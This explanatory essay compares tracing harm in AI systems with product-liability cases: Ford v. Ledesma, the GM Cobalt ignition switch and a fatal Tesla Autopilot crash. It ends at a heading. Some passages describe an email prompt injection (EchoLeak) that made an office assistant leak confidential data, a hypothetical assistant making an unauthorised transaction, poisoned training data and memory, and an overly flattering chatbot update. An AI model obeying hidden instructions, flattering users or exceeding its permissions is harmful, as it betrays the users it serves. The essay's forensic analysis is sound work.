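# Tracing harm to flaws in AI models and to defects in physical products

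## What it takes to trace a harm to its cause

Causal attribution means finding out what produced a harm. Accident investigators do it to prevent a repeat, and courts do it to decide who should pay. It has long been applied to manufactured goods, where product liability law rests on it, but it is new for artificial intelligence. Most of the AI systems at issue run on a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that it acquired in training. Many now work as agents, which can run code, send email or spend money on a user's behalf as well as answer questions. Researchers who study how to work out why an agent did damage call their field AI forensics.

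### Four questions

Whether a harm involves a truck or a chatbot, investigators need to establish which system acted, which part of it was at fault, how the flaw got there, and whether the flaw caused this particular harm.

*Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas case, shows that identifying the product and the part that failed may not establish what caused an accident. *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a CALI torts casebook, reprints the case at length. In June 1999, Tiburicio Ledesma's three-month-old Ford pickup hit two parked cars and a kerb in Austin. Nobody disputed which vehicle was involved, or that its rear axle assembly had come apart and the drive shaft had then dislodged. The broken axle was consistent with both Ledesma's account, that it came loose and made him lose control, and Ford's, that he hit the cars and the impact tore it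 loose.

The jury sided with Ledesma, 11 to 1, and awarded $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether one of the u-bolts, which hold the axle to the springs, departed from Ford's specifications. In Texas, a product's failure is generally not enough to prove a defect. The plaintiff has to identify a specific defect and rule out the other possible causes.

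Investigators may not even know which version of an AI model caused a harm, because a provider may update or retire a model without notice. The model they test in June may not be the one that did the damage in May. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that the field lacks what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version and settings that produced it.

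### The but-for test

Courts usually decide whether a flaw caused a harm by first asking whether the harm would have happened without the flaw. If not, the flaw is a but-for cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

A harm can have many but-for causes. Suppose one driver runs a red light, another turns without signalling, and they collide. The crash would not have happened if either had driven properly, so each lapse is a but-for cause, and proving one driver's lapse does not clear the other. In conversation, people name whichever cause seems most direct or most informative, but the Court said explicitly that this habit does not govern the legal analysis.

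The habit of naming a single cause matters for AI because people's choice of cause depends on how they picture the system. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged chains of events involving a user, a developer and an AI. They held the AI more responsible when it had chosen its own means. They also judged the developer highly causal, despite the developer's distance from the outcome. When the experimenters split the AI into a language model and an agentic part, participants attributed more of the causation to the agentic part. These findings describe people's intuitions and don't help identify which part failed in a real incident.

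With software, an investigator can sometimes carry out the but-for test instead of imagining the result, as they must after a vehicle crash. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this for agents that fail at a task. It treats the log of a failed run as a series of steps, replaces one step with a corrected version, keeps the earlier steps unchanged and reruns the later ones. A language model drafts several corrections for each step. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 if none does.

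A score of 1 means that a different action at that step would have rescued the run, which can be true even if the step was not itself a mistake. For example, an agent that goes wrong at step three might have caught the error at step nine. The same agent can also act differently on two runs of the same task, so a single rescued run may mean little. It is sounder to repeat the test many times against a matched control, a copy of the situation that differs only in the suspected cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) follows this principle, counting an element of an agent's surroundings as a cause only if changing that element alone lowers harm. Conditions may still change between attempts, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats such reruns as a test of an attribution, not as proof of it.

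The but-for test also has an older gap, which appears when two causes are each sufficient for the harm. If two fires merge and either alone would have burned a house down, neither counts as a but-for cause, because the other would still have burned the house down. The same problem arises when an agent has two flaws, each sufficient for the harm.

### What counts as a defect

Many but-for causes are blameless, such as the truck having an engine. Product law narrows these causes to defects, which are faults in how a maker built, designed or explained a product that make it unreasonably unsafe. The American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, sorts defects into three categories in its influential statement of US law, the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*.

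A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was, such as a bolt that leaves the factory softer than the drawing specifies. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design leaves the product not reasonably safe, as with a space heater that stays on when it tips over. The same test applies to warning defects, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design. A drain cleaner has a warning defect if its label doesn't mention that mixing it with bleach gives off poisonous gas.

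The evidence a plaintiff needs depends on how the flaw arose, which is why the Texas court cared so much about the wording of the jury's question. To prove a manufacturing defect, a plaintiff compares the unit with its specification. To prove a design defect in Texas, the plaintiff must show that a safer alternative design existed. A jury asked only about a dangerous "condition" could find for the plaintiff without proof of either defect.

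### Why physical parts suit this kind of inquiry

A car is assembled from components that an engineer can examine, test and replace separately. Each component has a drawing that fixes its dimensions and material, and usually a part number. US reporting rules for recalls depend on this. In a recall, a maker must notify owners and remedy every unit that shares a safety defect. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), a regulation from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, requires a maker that reports defective equipment to give the component's generic name, its part number and, where available, the dates of manufacture. The maker must also describe the defect and, where applicable, its physical location, explain how the recalled units differ from similar ones it is not recalling, and estimate what percentage of the recalled units have the defect.

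Parts also tend to survive the accident, so experts for both sides can measure the same broken bolt years later. If the bolt is too damaged to be informative, an engineer can load others from the same batch until they break. This doesn't guarantee an answer. Ledesma's axle assembly survived, but the experts still disagreed about whether it broke before or during the collision.

### The layers of an AI product

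An AI product also has parts, though of very different kinds. One can think of them as layers, each held by a different party and lost at a different rate.

| Layer | What it is | Who can usually examine it | How well the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The data, feedback and learning methods that produce the model | The developer | Best of all the layers |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | The developer, or anyone else who holds a copy | Well, though a provider may swap the version in service |
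| System prompt | Standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives the model before the user's own words | The developer or the deployer | Often gone with the request unless someone logged it |
| Scaffold | The surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and checks; also known as a harness | The deployer | Settings change with each update |
| User's words | The request and the conversation around it | The user, and the deployer if it keeps logs | As long as the logs do |
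| Outside data | Web pages, emails, stored documents and tool results that the model reads along the way | Often a third party | May change or vanish at any time |

Some of these layers, such as the system prompt, behave much like components. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Because a system prompt is text, an engineer who suspects such an instruction can read it, delete it and run the conversation again. The engineer can check for a faulty filter in the scaffold in the same way.

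In the weights, by contrast, an investigator suspects a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as flattering a user who seems upset or pressing on after a warning. Engineers generally can't point to a set of weights that holds only this tendency, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. They therefore can't replace it as they would a defective part, and attempts to edit a model directly have sometimes made it worse at other tasks. Developers may write down how they want a model to behave, but no document gives the correct value of each weight, so nobody can check a weight as they would check a part's dimensions against a drawing. A disposition is visible only in what the model does, and often only some of the time.

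As with a physical part, an AI model can be tested repeatedly after a harm. Copies of its weights are exact, more alike than any two bolts, so anyone who holds them can put the model through the same situation many times. Investigators without the weights can establish less. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the assistant's store, hidden instructions in something it read (a prompt injection), a model update or weak checks on its transaction tool. The provider has the weights and training data, and links the steering to poisoned examples. The firm has only its logs and documents, and can establish that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. An outside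 regulator can demonstrate a harmful pattern but can't tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs, and by then the provider has updated the model.

Even the provider's finding has limits. Methods that trace behaviour to training data or probe a model's internal activity produce what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call forensic indicators, which are often approximate and hard for anyone else to reproduce. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues doubt that tools for reading a model's internals will be practical for investigations in the near term. To tell a model's fault from its deployer's, they suggest the cruder method of running the same prompts on the model without its scaffold, and separately checking the system prompt, any additional training data and the documents that the system retrieved. If the model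 makes the same error without the scaffold, the fault is more likely to lie in its weights.

### Sorting the causes of an agent's failure

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a method for sorting out what went wrong in the layers. The method is adapted from the way fields such as aviation analyse human error, and it divides the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

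System factors are the training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold, which stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to each use, and cover how the user defined the task, what tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes the agent makes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation) or fail to understand that a subscription means billing the customer every month (understanding). It might also build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available (decision), or leave out error handling (action). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and do not claim that agents have human-like minds.

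The categories describe links in a causal chain, so one incident will normally involve several. The worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data. The scaffold had failed to filter the email (system), and an attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read (context). The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for its user's, or it may have recognized that they came from someone else and complied anyway. Public information does not show which happened, and the two errors might well need different fixes.

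To settle such points, Ezell and colleagues say, investigators need three sorts of information:

- activity logs, meaning the inputs and outputs of the model and of each piece of the scaffold, including any reasoning that the model wrote out on the way (which does not always match how it reached its answer);
- system documentation and access, above all the exact version, its settings and a log of recent changes, and in severe cases access to the model itself;
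- details of the tools: what they allowed the agent to do, what state they were in before and after, and what errors they returned.

Much of this is private, so they would put redacted logs in the incident report and have developers keep the full set for investigators. But when they wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some business customers to store nothing.

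The scheme generates hypotheses but leaves the testing to others, which is a limitation because plausible hypotheses are easy to produce. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warns that language models acting as investigators tend to settle on a likely-looking failure before they have gone through the evidence. A fault in one layer can also look convincingly like a fault in another. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a case in which tampering with a memory shared by several agents was mistaken for misalignment, a fault in the model's own aims. An operator who makes that mistake will retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place. Trout and colleagues adopt the three categories but would add the deployer's decisions, such as whether it ignored warnings from testing, because the best aviation inquiries almost always look at the organisation behind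 the technical failure.

### Harm without an event

All of these methods assume an incident with a time and a place, such as a crash, a leak or a transaction. Diffuse harm, which is spread over many people or a long time, has no single event to investigate. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its ChatGPT service, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. If some users made worse decisions that week because a chatbot had praised their bad ideas, few of them would have known it, and none could have said exactly when the harm happened. An investigator would have no single run of the model to repeat with the flaw removed. The evidence would have to come from comparing many conversations or many users, and such a comparison can show that an update does harm on average without showing whether it harmed any particular person.

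## The General Motors ignition switch: a defect traced to one part

In the 2000s, General Motors (GM) sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. The harm occurred in separate crashes, each with a date and a place, and the suspect part was small enough to hold in one hand. In 2004, GM engineers saw a Cobalt stall on a test track when the driver's knee grazed the key. The company did not start recalling the cars until February 2014, and a compensation fund later attributed 124 deaths to the switch.

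### How the switch failed

A Cobalt's engine works while the key is in the "run" position. One position back, in "accessory", the engine is off and only features such as the radio have power. A spring-loaded pin called a detent plunger holds the key in run by pressing into a notch in a plate inside the switch. Turning the key pushes the pin out of the notch, which takes little force if the pin is short and the spring is weak.

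Engineers measure this resistance as torque, or turning force, in newton-centimetres (N-cm). GM's specification called for 20 N-cm, give or take 5, so a switch below 15 should have been rejected. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014) describes how a switch below that limit went into production. In February 2002 an engineer at Delphi, the supplier, told GM's Ray DeGiorgio that the torque was as low as 9.5 N-cm. The engineer warned that raising it could crack parts, wear out the mechanism early or disrupt the electrical functions. DeGiorgio, who was responsible for the switch and had set the tolerance, left the torque as it was.

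General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch*, a set of slides for the company's recall reviews, shows how much weight on the key ring would turn the key at different switch torques. At 20 N-cm, a steady weight of about 3.6 to 4.2 pounds would turn it, depending on the tilt of the steering column. At 10 N-cm, 1.8 to 2.1 pounds would be enough. A fob and three keys weigh only a fifth of a pound, but GM had recorded a jolt of 13.1 times gravity when another model hit a test pothole. Under that jolt, the same keys would pull with a force of 2.66 pounds, which is enough to turn the 10 N-cm switch and just short of the 2.7 pounds needed at the 15 N-cm limit. The calculation is rough, since a jolt lasts only an instant, but it suggests that an ordinary bunch of keys could turn the weaker switch.

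When the key slips out of the run position, the engine stops and the steering and brakes lose power assistance, so they still work but take much more effort. The airbags also stop working, because the module that senses a crash and fires them disables its sensing program. One slip could therefore cause a crash and leave the occupants without airbags. In the airbag failures that GM collected, though, the cars had already left the road, and some had hit smaller objects before the main impact. If those earlier jolts turned the key, the switch contributed to the injuries but not to the loss of control.

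### What the early investigators saw

The airbag module also stores a few seconds of data from a crash, which in a Cobalt include the key's position. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, therefore had the relevant evidence as early as 2005.

In July of that year a 16-year-old driver died in Maryland when her Cobalt hit a tree and the airbags did not fire. NHTSA sent a contractor, Calspan (2005), whose report includes a printout from the car's data recorder that lists the power mode as "Accessory". Calspan's investigators did not discuss this when they interpreted the data. They concluded that the airbag system had been in working order and had not fired because the car slowed only gradually at first. The crash also had other obvious causes. The driver had been drinking, wore no seat belt and was doing 69 mph in a 25 mph area. Her engine was still at full throttle at the last reading, a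 second before the crash. A stall is therefore very unlikely to have sent the car off the road, and the switch at most kept the airbags from firing.

The key's position got more attention after a crash in Wisconsin in October 2006. A Cobalt carrying three teenagers left the road, went airborne over the edge of a driveway and hit a clump of trees, killing two of them. Indiana University Transportation Research Center's *On-Site Air Bag Non-Deployment Investigation* (2007), also done under contract to NHTSA, reports that the recorder again showed the ignition in "accessory" and that a sheriff's deputy had found the switch jammed there. The investigators found a GM bulletin about drivers accidentally switching off the ignition, and at least six complaints from owners who had experienced this. The recorded speed was 71 mph until three seconds before the crash and zero after that. The investigators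 suggested that the driver's leg or knee had knocked the key as the car went airborne. The timing roughly fits, since a car travelling at 71 mph would cover the 57 metres from the driveway to the trees in about 1.8 seconds.

The Indiana investigators did not decide whether having the key in accessory had disabled the airbags. The first tree had given way, so the impact might have been too soft to trigger them. Choosing between the two explanations required working out from the wiring whether the airbags could fire with the key in accessory, which was beyond the investigators' assignment. Keith Young, a state trooper who examined the same wreck, concluded that the switch had caused the airbags to fail. CBS News' *Engineer's "switch from hell" began GM recall woes* credits the Indiana team with the same finding, but their report is more cautious.

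NHTSA's defect investigators did not pursue the wiring question because they thought they knew the answer. According to testimony by the agency's acting head, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (Friedman, 2014), they understood that airbags stayed armed for up to 60 seconds after losing power, and GM's service literature supported this. But a car that loses power in a crash is not in the same state as one whose key has moved to accessory.

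The defect was also hard to see in the statistics. Airbags are designed not to fire in many crashes, so a count of unfired airbags includes many that worked correctly. In 2007 an agency panel reviewed the evidence, including 43 incidents in which airbags might have failed. It found that the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, which had the same switch, did no worse than similar cars, and it opened no formal investigation. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) is scathing about this, because the agency had both the trooper's report and its own contractors' work. The criticism seems fair where the wiring is concerned. One engineering check would have corrected the 60-second belief, and the agency could have found which check to make in the Indiana report.

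### Comparing two switches

The proof came from a lawsuit that Brooke Melton's parents brought against GM after she died, aged 29, in a 2010 crash in Georgia in her 2005 Cobalt. NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014), an article from an American engineers' society, recounts the search for the cause. A mechanic working for the family's lawyer first suspected the power steering, which had its own recall, but data from the airbag module and diagnostic tests ruled it out. The lawyer then brought in Mark Hood, an engineer who specialises in failed parts. Preliminary tests showed that a switch from a 2005 Cobalt turned more easily than a replacement bought from a dealer. Hood gathered more switches from wrecked cars from model years 2005 to 2008, measured their torque, studied X-rays and took them apart.

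His firm's measurements appear in McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch*, which became a congressional exhibit:

| Measurement | Switch from a 2005 Cobalt | New replacement switch |
|---|---|---|
| Torque to turn from run to accessory (GM required 15 to 25 N-cm) | 9.24 N-cm | 17.57 N-cm |
| Length of plunger | 5.9 mm | 7.0 mm |
| Length of plunger and spring together | 10.6 mm | 12.2 mm |

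Wear is an unlikely explanation for the difference in torque between the old switch and the new one, because their parts also differed in length. GM later confirmed that the new plunger was taller and its spring had more coils, which wear could not have caused. The firm also measured the plunger's height in switches from successive years. It barely changed between 2005 and 2006, then rose from 3.95 mm in a car built in August 2006 to 4.77 mm in one built the following March, because the part had been redesigned in between.

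The comparison proved that GM had changed the switch and that the earlier version was far weaker than GM's own specification required, but it could not show that the key had moved in any given crash. Investigators still needed data from the car's recorder, or a wreck with the key out of the run position, to show that.

The Meltons' complaint, from the law firm Beasley Allen (2014), alleged three faults in combination: the weak switch, a key position low enough for a knee to bump, and a slot in the key's head that let the ring hang lower. Each could be a but-for cause of the same slip. A simulation in GM's slides casts some doubt on how much the key's position mattered. With a large male driver, ten other GM models left less room between knee and key than the Cobalt did.

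The complaint described all three as design defects. That is reasonable, but the switch does not fit neatly into the American Law Institute's categories. A part weaker than its specification sounds like a manufacturing defect, yet the engineer in charge had approved it, and GM then installed it in car after car.

### Why it took a decade

GM's engineers knew almost from the start that the key could slip and stall the car. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated the delayed recall for GM's board, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that the engineers who looked into the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would also fail. They thought a driver could, with effort, steer a stalled car to the side of the road, so they treated stalling as a matter of customer satisfaction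 rather than safety.

Once they had classed it that way, a repair had to justify its cost. *Document Binder Index* (House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, 2014) lists an engineering inquiry into drivers' knees turning the key, which GM closed because no solution was an "acceptable business case". GM's slides mention another inquiry, opened in October 2004 because the key turned too easily. The company closed it without action because the part "met requirements", but measuring the torque would have shown that it did not.

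Instead, GM told its dealers to warn customers. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a February 2005 notice that named the low torque as the cause, said the car could stall and advised drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. GM sent the notice to dealers but not to owners. A later bulletin left out the word "stall", which GM staff considered a "hot" word that might suggest a safety problem.

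That detail makes it harder to blame the whole delay on ignorance. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objects that stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case over loss of power on the road. In May 2004, GM also gave NHTSA officials a demonstration meant to show that a stall in a moving car was not a safety issue, but the officials declined to rule out recalls. If the Center is right, the stalls were dangerous enough to give GM grounds for a recall, even if it knew nothing about the airbag failures that made the defect deadlier.

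DeGiorgio approved the longer plunger and spring for the switch in April 2006. Accounts differ on whether the change cost nothing or 90 cents a part. The redesigned switch should have had a new part number, but it kept the old one, and Valukas concluded that this concealed the change from GM's own investigators. DeGiorgio said under oath that he did not remember authorising the change.

The part number mattered because the redesign had made possible a nearly matched comparison between cars with the weak switch and similar cars with the stronger one. GM's slides list 248 reports of possible key movement for 2005 models, 134 for 2006, 22 for 2007 and three for the next three model years combined. The older cars had been on the road longer, but the yearly rate per 100,000 cars also fell, from 19.6 for 2005 models to 1.3 for 2007 models. Anyone who knew about the redesign would have had reason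 to suspect the switch, but investigators who believed that every car had the same switch had reason to look elsewhere.

Some people came close to discovering the change in the switch earlier. John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's liability lawyers, noticed that the airbag problems stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. *How one rogue employee can upend a whole company* (Taylor and Ziegler, 2014) reports that a safety engineer asked DeGiorgio about this in 2009, and DeGiorgio said nothing relevant had changed. In May 2012, several months before Hood joined the Melton case, GM staff measured the torque in 44 cars at a salvage yard. Confusion persisted even after this. A slide in General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment*, an earlier version of the recall presentation, states that the switch's mechanical characteristics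 were the same in every model year, but the next line mentions a revision that made it harder to turn.

The figures also didn't fit the redesign perfectly. The rate of reports fell by more than half between the 2005 and 2006 models, before the new switch existed. And four of the five airbag failures reported for 2007 models were in cars built after November 2006, when GM believes it began installing the new switch. Those failures may have had other causes, or the date may be wrong. The reports could raise a suspicion about the switch, but someone had to open the part to confirm it.

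GM learned of Hood's discovery in April 2013. Delphi confirmed the redesign that October, but GM did not announce a recall until the following February. CBS News reports that nobody told the recall committee about the deaths at first.

### From a trace to a recall

Hood's comparison helped one family's lawsuit, but removing the switch from other people's cars fell under recall law, which relies on different evidence. Friedman's testimony describes the procedure. A maker that finds a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety must report it to NHTSA within five business days. The report must describe the defect and include a chronology of how the maker reached its decision. The maker then writes to the owners, repairs the cars free of charge and tells NHTSA for six quarters how many it has fixed. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, but to enforce the order in court the agency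 must prove both the defect and the unreasonable risk.

A recall does not require proof that the defect caused any particular crash. This makes a recall much easier to justify than a verdict for one victim, which is appropriate because its purpose is to prevent future crashes. The weakness is that the five-day reporting period starts only when the manufacturer decides it has a safety defect, so GM reported nothing while it regarded stalling as an inconvenience. NHTSA can challenge the delay afterwards, and it opened an inquiry into GM's timing on 26 February 2014, but the most it could impose was a civil penalty of $35 million.

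GM also had to work out which cars to recall. A carmaker has to find cars that are already with customers, whereas an AI developer can withdraw a model version from its own servers. NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014) records that GM's first report, on 7 February, covered 619,122 cars, all 2005 to 2007 Cobalts or 2007 Pontiac G5s. It left out the Ion and the Chevrolet HHR, which had the same switch. According to GM's slides, these models looked safe because there were no airbag reports for the HHR and only two, both unconfirmed, for the Ion. But the Ion's recorder, unlike the Cobalt's, did not store crash data when the key was in the accessory position, so the crashes investigators were looking for would have left no record of the key's position.

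By 28 March the recall had grown to about 2.1 million vehicles. It now covered both models and cars from the 2008 to 2011 model years, which GM added that day because repair shops might have fitted them with old switches. This was hard to rule out because the old and new switches had the same part number. If GM had given the new switch its own number, it could have identified the cars at risk far more precisely. The worldwide total came to about 2.6 million.

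### Which deaths to attribute to the switch

By the summer of 2014, nobody disputed that the switch was defective or that it could disable the airbags. That established what injury law calls general causation, meaning that the product can cause this kind of harm. Specific causation, meaning that the switch caused a particular person's death, was still undecided in almost every case. Valukas left those decisions to the courts and to Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer GM had hired to run a compensation fund.

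GM's recorder data show why the decisions were hard. In the 23 reported airbag failures in the first group of recalled models, the key was in accessory in 13 cases, off in one, and in run, the normal driving position, in eight. The recorder had stored nothing in the remaining case. So the slipping key probably did not explain about a third of these failures, even though the cars had the bad switch.

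Even if the switch was in "accessory", several steps must still be proved to link it to the deaths. In the Wisconsin crash, the key probably moved only after the car had left the road, so the switch may not have caused the crash. The airbags might not have deployed anyway, because the tree gave way. According to the Indiana investigators, the front passenger died of head injuries after the unbelted passenger behind her was thrown into her seat, and it is hard to tell how much an airbag would have helped. The other girl who died was in the back seat, which had no front airbag.

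GM had counted 13 deaths. Camille Biros, the fund's deputy administrator, said in Fortune's *Number of GM victims who can receive compensation rises to 19* (2014) that GM had relied "solely on the engineering", whereas the fund's review was more liberal. Claimants had to show that the switch was the proximate cause of the death or injury, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility. They could use circumstantial evidence, which mattered because many of the cars had been scrapped years earlier. The fund disregarded the driver's own faults, such as drinking or speeding, which is consistent with the but-for test.

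The fund's other rules were strict. It considered only certain models, allowed no appeals, and rejected claims if the airbags had deployed, since that indicated that the key was in the run position. According to a summary by the law firm MRB Law, the early rejections were mainly due to the type of car and the airbags.

The fund received 4,343 claims. Just Auto's *Over 90% accept GM ignition switch compensation offers* reports that 473 of them were for deaths. In July 2015, after the fund had completed its review, Claims Journal (2015) reported that the fund had found 3,499 claims ineligible and another 453 deficient. Insurance Journal's *GM Settles Ignition Victims Claims for $600 Million* (2015) reports that the fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, for which GM paid $594 million, separately from its $900 million settlement with the Justice Department. The fund therefore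 accepted about one death claim in four and one injury claim in 14.

Feinberg's fund counted almost ten times as many deaths as GM had from the same defect. Much of the increase came from the fund's lower standard of proof and from claims that GM's engineers had not assessed. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people would be alive if the switch had met its specification. The fund may have paid for some deaths that an airbag would not have prevented, and it could not count deaths for which families never filed or lacked the paperwork. GM still agreed to adopt the fund's number as its official death toll.

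## A fatal Tesla Autopilot crash: a learned system with a crash record

Harm from AI is often harder to trace than the harm done by GM's switch, because the system is learned and because the harm may be diffuse. These two reasons are easy to confuse, but *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida lawsuit, involves only the first. The case concerns driving software that partly learned to recognise its surroundings from labelled examples, but the harm happened in one crash, at a known minute, and the car recorded what it had detected.

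On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

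### The last minute of the drive

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot combined Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. The car could also warn of a collision and brake in an emergency. Engineers class Autopilot as a Level 2 system, so the driver must keep watching the road.

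On Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it, but Autosteer kept steering. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning of any of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and recorded no reason.

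McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. But a video made from the car's data shows it detecting a vehicle only about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, according to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. A driver who looked up at a chime that late could have done little, though hard braking by the car might have taken off most of the speed.

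The stop sign offered a better chance to avoid the crash. The car recognised it from about 200 feet away, and Tesla's reconstruction put the Tahoe roughly 137 feet beyond the sign, which left nearly four seconds before the impact. But McGee knew that this version of Autopilot did not stop for signs.

### The missing crash data

NHTSA's contractors could read a Cobalt's crash recorder themselves, but the plaintiffs in the Tesla case took years to get the car's data. Thadani and Siddiqui recount that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers within moments of the crash. After the servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as was routine.

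About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive but told Riso it was corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

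In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got both computers back from the Highway Patrol and turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because starting it could set off a software update and destroy the evidence, so he worked from a copy. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

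Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. This seems to conflict with testimony from a manager on its Autopilot team, who said that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it.

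Both sides then relied on the video. Tesla argued it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued it showed the car failing to warn its driver that the road was ending. Unlike a broken axle, this record was useful only to someone who could decode it. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

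### Faults that needed no look inside the network

Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claims that the car was defectively manufactured and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it (Fortune, 2025). The claims of defective design and inadequate warnings went ahead. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to show that this car departed from Tesla's specifications, which would have made little sense for a neural network because its weights have no specification.

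Florida's definition of a design defect also helped the plaintiffs. A design is defective there if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Unlike Texas, Florida does not require proof of a safer alternative design. Tesla objected that Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert on AI safety, did not know enough about how Autopilot interacted with the emergency brakes. The District Court held that she did not need to explain this interaction. She could testify that the car had detected obstacles and done nothing, and that a reasonable buyer would have expected more.

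Much of the plaintiffs' case concerned where drivers could switch Autopilot on. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but Card Sound Road had cross traffic, pedestrians and no central divider. The car had the map data to distinguish between these kinds of road, and already limited its speed by road type. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, argued that Tesla could have used the same data to make Autopilot unavailable there, a restriction known as geofencing. General Motors already did this with its Super Cruise system. Tesla answered that Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed stricter limits, and that industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use a Level 2 system.

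The plaintiffs also criticised how the car monitored its driver. It measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and after three ignored warnings it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". Strikeouts did little to restrain McGee, who had 23 in three months, according to Tesla's logs. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and restarted Autopilot, after an average of two and a half minutes. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

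Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the final 20 seconds. Cummings thought this supported her case, since McGee had a hand on the wheel while looking at the floor. A camera aimed at his face could have detected that he was looking down.

The dispute over warnings was mainly about how Tesla had described the system. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. McGee said he had known that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, and that statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had not influenced his purchase. But he also said that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. A person can believe both,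 just as a ship's captain can be responsible for the ship but trust the first mate to steer. Bloom used much the same comparison when she sent the question to the jury.

### Whether he would have crashed anyway

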